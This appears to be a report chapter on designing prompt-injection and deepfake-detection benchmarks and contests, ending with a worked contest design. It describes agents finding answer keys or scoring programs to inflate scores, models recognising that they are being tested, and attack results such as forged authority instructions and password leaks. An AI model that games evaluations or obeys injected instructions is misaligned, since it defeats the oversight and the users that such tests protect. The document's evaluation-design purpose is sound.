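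Agents that can hack an outside company might also reach an evaluation's answers or its scoring program. Organisers therefore have to keep the scoring material from the system under test as well as from its makers. In a forensic contest, organisers only had to hide the answers from the teams and stop their programs from sending test items out. An agent that can read files, run code and search the web could find an answer key in its own workspace or on a public website. It could then score highly on items that were absent from its training data, and the usual contamination checks would not reveal the cause.

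The safest arrangement is to put the scoring program on a separate machine that the agent has no password for and no network route to. The agent's machine would hold only what a real user would provide, and the organiser would copy the result to the scoring machine after the agent finishes. Some tasks need feedback, such as software tests that a programmer would normally run. The organiser can supply these tests and keep a different set for scoring. Blocking web access is simple, but it makes many tasks less realistic and may suggest to the agent that it is being tested. If a task needs the web, the organiser can record the agent's searches and check whether it found the benchmark.

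### Openness and secrecy

Secrecy protects a benchmark's items, but it also hides their errors, because outsiders can review only the questions they can see. Stanford HAI cites a review of popular benchmarks that found invalid questions made up from 2 per cent of one mathematics test to 42 per cent of another, GSM8K. Public records also made much of the Chatbot Arena dispute possible, because Singh and colleagues used almost 2 million comparisons that the site had released.

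With a secret benchmark, people have to trust the organiser that the items and the judge are sound. That trust is hard to justify when the judge makes mistakes. In its answers to questions about the jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons says that the judge's error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions. It withholds the attack texts to avoid helping attackers, and it also withholds the names of the systems. Withholding the names protects neither the prompts nor the public, and it means buyers cannot use the results to choose a product.

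Benchmark organisers have the strongest reason to keep the current items and the judge secret, because scores lose their meaning once developers can train against either. They have little reason to withhold the method, the error rates or the history of who tested what, since publishing these gives developers few ways to raise a score dishonestly.

Random sampling also lets outsiders partly check hidden items. AILuminate's practice and official prompts come from the same pool, so reviewers can use a public random sample of the practice set to estimate the quality of both. If they examined 300 public prompts and found 15 invalid, they could estimate that 5 per cent of the official prompts were invalid too, give or take about 2.5 percentage points. Checking the official grades would still require an independent auditor to see the hidden prompts and answers under a confidentiality agreement.

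An organiser can also publish items after retiring them, which lets outsiders check old grades without exposing the current test set. However, later models may train on the retired items and learn what a safety test looks like. They could then recognise the next version of the benchmark more easily, even if none of its prompts had leaked.

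## Design principles and the arguments for them

Organisers face many trade-offs, such as when to publish retired test items, and they can settle most of them before launch. The eight principles here are based on what went wrong in earlier contests. Each has a drawback, and some conflict with each other.

### Existing advice

*On AI & Media Integrity*, from Partnership on AI, describes a committee that helped to shape the scoring, leaderboard and rules on access to models for Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge. Its members came from Facebook, the BBC, The New York Times and the human rights group WITNESS. Partnership on AI published its recommendations for future work in March 2020. *A Report on the Deepfake Detection Challenge*, also from the organisation, argues that journalists and fact-checkers need more access to detection tools, but that people who make malicious fakes must not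 get them.

Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) lists more of the recommendations. Scoring rules should be hard to game and allow for how rare fakes are. Organisers should have red teams attack the detectors, and should hold contests often because the technology changes within months. They should give some parties the winning code at once and publish it 6 to 12 months later. Part of the prize money should go towards making the tools easier to use.

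The results of later contests support most of this advice, but two of the recommendations need further rules. A red-team exercise is hard to interpret unless the organiser states what the attackers knew and how much they could spend. Frequent contests don't show whether detectors are improving unless each contest reuses some systems and test items from earlier ones.

General guides to machine-learning contests are more specific about measurement. Escalante and colleagues advise organisers to choose one primary question, express it in one simple metric and put other questions in separate tracks. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) also recommends a single score, and describes a particle physics contest that replaced AUC with a measure better suited to very unbalanced data. *How to Host a Data Competition* (2019) recommends designing the datasets around the host's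 questions, so that the host learns more than who won. These guides mostly cover problems in which nobody alters the data to defeat the winning entry, so a safety contest also needs rules for attackers.

### State the threat model and the claim

Before collecting any data, the organiser should write down the claim that the winning score is meant to justify, such as "An attacker who controls one email and has 100 attempts can make this assistant leak a file in fewer than a tenth of our scenarios."

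Details that seem minor can change a competition's results. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) describes Security Arena, a benchmark and contest in which AI attackers try to manipulate AI agents. In one experiment, attacks succeeded in 57 per cent of battles when the defending agent started afresh after each attempt, and in 31 per cent when it remembered earlier attempts. A published success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the organiser says which condition applied.

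A precise claim covers fewer situations. In the 2026 prompt-injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, the agent had only one turn, so the results don't cover an attacker who builds up to a request over several messages. Real attackers won't stay within a threat model, but without one, a buyer can't tell which attackers the test left out.

### Hold out whole families

Users will meet generators and attacks that didn't exist when the developers built the system, so the test should include whole families of both that competitors haven't seen. Even the leading teams in the SAFE video contest did worse on held-out generators.

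Attack families are harder to hold out, because people invent attacks during the contest. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) describe one solution in *LLMail-Inject*. Their 839 participants wrote emails intended to make an AI assistant send an unauthorised message. For the second phase, the organisers blocked first-phase attacks and close paraphrases of them, so participants had to find new ones.

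A test needs many new families, and each takes considerable resources to produce. The organiser may also misjudge which families will be difficult, as the organisers of the environmental sound contest did. This is a good reason to hold out several kinds of material, including old methods, but not to test only on familiar material.

### Ration feedback and keep a second hidden set

Competitors use whatever information they can get. *Challenges in Representation Learning* (2013) reports that within days of one contest's launch, someone had labelled the entire public test set by hand. The organisers released the final test set only after teams had frozen their models.

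Attackers can also get feedback from the system they are attacking. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, describe a contest in which teams built defences to stop a language model from revealing a secret string, then attacked one another's defences. Attackers could practise freely against random secrets, but in the scored stage they lost 50 points for every new chat. Some could tell whether they had the right secret without using a scored attempt, because the defence's filter changed any reply that contained it.

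*Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) suggests that a single evaluation on hidden data may be the cleanest design, but notes that organisers compromise to save money or keep competitors interested. The main arguments against strictly rationing feedback are that it helps teams build better systems, as it seems to have done in SAFE audio, and that the large study of Kaggle contests found little overfitting. But those contests ranked teams on a second hidden set, which lets an organiser give generous feedback on the first.

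### Separate data makers from competitors

People who know how a test was made can tune a system to it, which is one reason Guan recommends an independent data team like NIST's.

Independence isn't enough, because data makers leave clues by accident. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, give examples from the contest platform Kaggle. In a contest to find artificial signals in radio telescope data, the organisers had generated the signals at a slightly lower numerical precision than the real background, and this tiny difference was enough to separate the two classes. In an earthquake contest, a few teams found an earlier research paper that described the test data. An organiser should therefore pay somebody outside the data team to try to win by cheating before the contest opens.

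This adds a second group of experts to the budget. The competitors may also know the most about attacks, so a contest that excludes their attacks could be too easy. The organiser can accept competitors' attacks but exclude each one from the score of the team that made it. Otherwise, a team can store fingerprints of its own fakes, as one ImageCLEF team did.

### Let attackers move after defences are fixed

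Attacks chosen in advance can make a defence look much stronger than it is, as Nasr and colleagues found with 12 published defences. In the SaTML contest, attackers who moved last broke all 44 accepted defences at least once. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for one defence, Progent. Of five defences that held off fixed attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent, Progent was the only one against which the paper's adaptive attack did no better than the fixed attacks.

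Attackers need both the last move and time to learn. In the main experiment by Jain and colleagues, attacks on three leading models succeeded in 0 to 1 per cent of battles in the first round and 8 to 17 per cent within 15 rounds. Part of the increase would come from extra attempts alone, but in a separate test, attackers that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 battles, while those that couldn't won none with the same number of attempts.

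Hiring skilled attackers costs money, and some organisers would rather spend it on getting a basic system to work. VentureBeat's *Facebook detection challenge winners spot deepfakes with 82% accuracy* quotes Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's technology chief, as saying that a reasonable baseline was probably more important at that point than worrying about adversarial examples. That priority is sensible for a new research problem, but not when people will use the score to choose a product.

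A stronger objection to freezing defences is that real defenders repair them. A company would fix a broken filter, so testing a frozen one could make the company's security look worse than it is. Abdelnabi and colleagues strengthened the defences between phases and let participants attack again. Allowing repairs only between rounds keeps the measurement clear while still accounting for how defenders respond.

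### Score at the point of use and show the worst group

A detector that does well on a balanced test can raise far too many false alarms when fakes are rare, as the SAFE video winner would on a large platform. The comparable measure for a defence around an AI agent is how much ordinary work it prevents. The SaTML organisers tested this before the attacks began and accepted only 44 of 72 defences.

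Averages can also hide opposite weaknesses. Jain and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower overall attack success rate than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in repeat tests attackers got Opus to disclose a password in 30 of 60 battles and Gemini in three. Forging an instruction from somebody in authority worked against Gemini 26 times out of 60 and never against Opus. A company should choose between them according to which failure would harm it more.

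The test must be larger, since each group needs enough items to give a meaningful result. Escalante and colleagues' advice to use one metric is also a fair objection to ranking on many numbers. The organiser can follow it by ranking on one number and publishing the others next to it. The organiser still needs to set a minimum standard for ordinary performance, or the winner may be a system that flags everything, like the top entries in the fairness contest that TranSpread described.

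### Plan access before launch

Competitors should know before they enter what will happen to their systems and attacks. The SaTML organisers told participants that all chats could become public, then released both the chats and the defences. They judged the risk of releasing them small because the attacks were specialised. Abdelnabi and colleagues also released their full dataset. Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 attacks, all of which worked on a Qwen model and failed on every closed model.

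These policies suit different contests. An attack that extracts a six-character secret from an old model is much less dangerous than one that works on a product in daily use. Strict rules may put off researchers who want to publish, and open rules may put off companies. The organiser also can't easily know in advance how dangerous the results will be, so they can set a default release date and name one person who may postpone it, for a stated reason and up to a stated limit.

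### Schedule reruns and set an expiry date

Sculley and colleagues suggest treating evaluation results as measurements at one point in time. With this in mind, the organisers of the Konwinski Prize, a software repair contest, froze the submitted models for three months and then tested them on problems that had appeared in the meantime. Dziemian and colleagues plan to update their results every quarter.

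Any expiry date is partly arbitrary, because a generator released next week could make a score obsolete, or nothing important might change for a year. But a buyer who sees a score without an expiry date may assume that it still holds. The date should apply only to evidence that a system is robust. Evidence that an attacker has broken a defence remains valid until somebody repairs the defence.

Reruns need funding long after the publicity has ended, and sponsors may prefer to pay for a new contest. An organiser can reduce the risk that a rerun goes unfunded by setting aside part of the prize money at the start.

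### What changes for language models

The rules on feedback, independent data makers, access and reruns apply to language models with little change. The others need more work.

Unlike a fake video, a jailbreak has no fixed right answer, because people can disagree about whether a reply is harmful. Prompt injection is easier to score when the organiser defines a forbidden action in advance and a program checks for it. The program can still be wrong. Jain and colleagues note that their checks could miss a protected value that an agent repeated while refusing to disclose it. People should therefore review the successes that affect the ranking and a sample of the failures.

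Holding out attack families is also less dependable, since a model may have read about an attack the organiser considers new. Sculley and colleagues' rule of thumb is to treat a test as leaked once anyone has shared it online or sent it over a network to a model. The rule is strict, since it prevents organisers from reusing items on most commercial models, but it is a reasonable default when the prize or a sale depends on the score.

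A language model can also recognise that it is being tested, so a competition needs matched scenarios. Because the model can also find the answers while it works, scoring should run on a separate machine and logs should be complete. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hacking contest in which teams using AI had to submit complete records of how they reached each answer. A team got no points for a correct answer if its record jumped to that answer without explanation.

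### Where the principles conflict

**Secrecy and scrutiny.** Sculley and colleagues would give up reproducibility to prevent leaks. Their argument is strong for items in current use, but a hidden test may contain errors that outsiders cannot find. They also describe a compromise, the FACTS Grounding benchmark, which publishes half its items. Outsiders can inspect the public half, and a model that scores much better on that half than on the private one may have trained on it.

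**Fresh items and comparability.** New items and new scoring rules both make it hard to compare results across years. In Xi and colleagues' contest, solving the challenges counted for 50 per cent of the score in 2024 and 30 per cent in 2025. After old items leak, they can still be used to compare systems that the teams froze before the leak.

**Realism and repeatability.** Human attackers and live websites are realistic, but nobody can repeat the same contest with them. Recordings only partly solve this. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attack sequences, 67 per cent of the trials succeeded against the same models and 12 per cent against other models. It makes sense to use live attackers for the ranking, and to replay their attacks several times when checking whether a repair has worked.

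**Easy entry and sequestered runs.** Sequestered runs cost money and exclude teams that can't package their software. Escalante and colleagues suggest keeping the early phase easy to enter and placing more demands on finalists. The SaTML organisers gave each team $20 of credit and a web page for building defences, so nobody needed special hardware. This worked because each defence consisted of a prompt and two filters. A contest for large detectors would need a bigger budget or fewer finalists.

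### A worked design for a prompt-injection contest

Suppose an organiser wants to help companies choose a defence for an AI office assistant. Teams will build defences around one open-weight model, which the organiser runs offline so that no test item leaves its machines. The organiser will publish this claim: "Attackers who knew how this defence works and had 240 attempts per scenario broke it in X per cent of scenarios from unfamiliar kinds of work."

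The attacker controls one document or email that the assistant reads. The attacker gets the defence's code, but not the random keys or markers it generates for each session, and can see the assistant's actions and replies. An attack succeeds if the assistant takes a forbidden action that the organiser defined in advance, such as sending a payroll file to an outside address.

An independent team writes 210 scenarios, and an outside tester tries to find shortcuts in them. The "new" kinds of work appear in neither the development set nor the feedback set.

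| Set | Scenarios | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 20, from four kinds of work | Public, with full transcripts |
| Feedback | 30, from the same four kinds | Hidden, with one total score a week for each team |
| Final, familiar | 40, from the same four kinds | Hidden until teams freeze their defences |
| Final, new | 80, from eight new kinds | Hidden until the freeze, and used for the ranking |
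| Sealed | 40, from the eight new kinds | Unused until the rerun |

This is about five times as many scenarios as in Dziemian and colleagues' contest, and writing them would probably be one of the largest costs. The organiser could save money by writing fewer scenarios and making small variations on each, but the variations would add little information about new situations.

During the eight-week building phase, each team may submit one defence a week. An automated attacker makes up to 20 attempts on each feedback scenario, and the team sees only its total score. Teams can therefore test eight times whether a change helped, without affecting the final scenarios. Each team then submits one final defence.

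**Ordinary work (one week).** The organiser runs every final defence on 2,000 harmless tasks in the same simulated offices as the attacks, so that the model can't use the setting to identify attacks. A defence fails if it wrongly refuses or raises an alarm on more than 12 tasks. A defence with a true error rate of 1 per cent would pass about 4 per cent of the time, and one with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent would pass about 79 per cent of the time. The assistant must also complete at least 95 per cent as many tasks as it does without the defence.

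In the two-week automated attack stage, three different AI attackers each make up to 60 attempts on every final scenario, and they can see the results of their own earlier attempts. The organiser uses three because Jain and colleagues found that pooling three attackers produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, although with three times the budget. The eight defences that do best on the new kinds of work go through to the last stage.

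Human attacks last three weeks. The organiser recruits 108 people and randomly assigns each of them 20 pairings of a defence and a scenario, with 30 attempts at each pairing. Two people attack each pairing of the 120 final scenarios with the eight finalists and an undefended assistant. Participants receive a fixed fee for finishing their assignments and a bonus for each success, so they have a reason to keep working on the strongest defences. In a further week, which doesn't count towards the ranking, they can attack whatever they like and earn prizes for new kinds of failure.

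The three AI attackers and two people share 240 attempts per scenario. That is more than twice 110, the highest median number of attempts that Nasr and colleagues' search needed when it succeeded. The attackers could still miss rare attacks, and each has only some of the 240 attempts to learn from. If 40 teams enter and 25 pass the test of ordinary work, the whole contest would need at most about 820,000 attempts, less than half as many as Gray Swan's 2025 contest.

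**Scoring.** The ranking uses the share of the 80 new scenarios that anybody broke. People check every success by a finalist's attackers. If attackers broke the winner in 20 scenarios, the score would be 25 per cent, with a margin of about 9.5 points if the scenarios were independent. But the organiser wants to predict results for other kinds of work, and the test has only eight new kinds. If the success rate varied between them with a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin would be

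2.36 × 15/√8 = 12.5 points

where 2.36 is the multiplier for eight groups.

Comparisons between defences are a little more precise because all the defences face the same scenarios. Suppose attackers broke only the runner-up in 18 scenarios, only the winner in six, and both in 14. The winner's failure rate would be 15 percentage points lower, with a margin of error of about 11.5 points if the scenarios were independent. If the gap were no larger than its margin of error, the organiser would announce a tie and split the prize.

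Alongside the ranking, the organiser publishes the results for familiar work, the worst result among the eight new kinds of work, the number of wrongful refusals, and the share of scenarios broken after 1, 10, 60 and 240 attempts. Each kind of work has ten scenarios, so five successes would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 24 to 76 per cent. The worst result is therefore too uncertain to decide the prize, but it is a reason to investigate.

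**Release.** Under the entry rules, the organiser will publish the method, scores and the checking program's error rates with the results. Developers of affected products get the successful attacks immediately. The organiser tries the attacks on commercial products and publishes those that fail on every product. The organiser publishes the remaining attacks, the finalists' code and the used scenarios after the rerun, in line with the delay of six to 12 months suggested in the Partnership on AI's recommendations.

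**The organiser reruns the competition after six months.** The original scores expire that day. New attackers, including the latest AI models, attack the eight unchanged finalists on the original 80 scenarios. The organiser randomly gives half of the attackers the successful attacks from the first round, and each half has the same budget as the original attackers. Teams can also enter repaired defences, which face the 40 sealed scenarios and 40 newly written ones. The old winner faces these too, to show whether the new scenarios are harder.

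Suppose the old winning defence's score rises from 25 to 30 per cent against attackers without the earlier attacks, and to 55 per cent against those who have them. The 5-point increase could be chance, but the extra 25 points would show that knowledge of the old attacks accounts for most of the rise. The organiser should then give users time to replace the defence before publishing those attacks. If both groups of attackers did about equally well, there would be little reason to delay publication.
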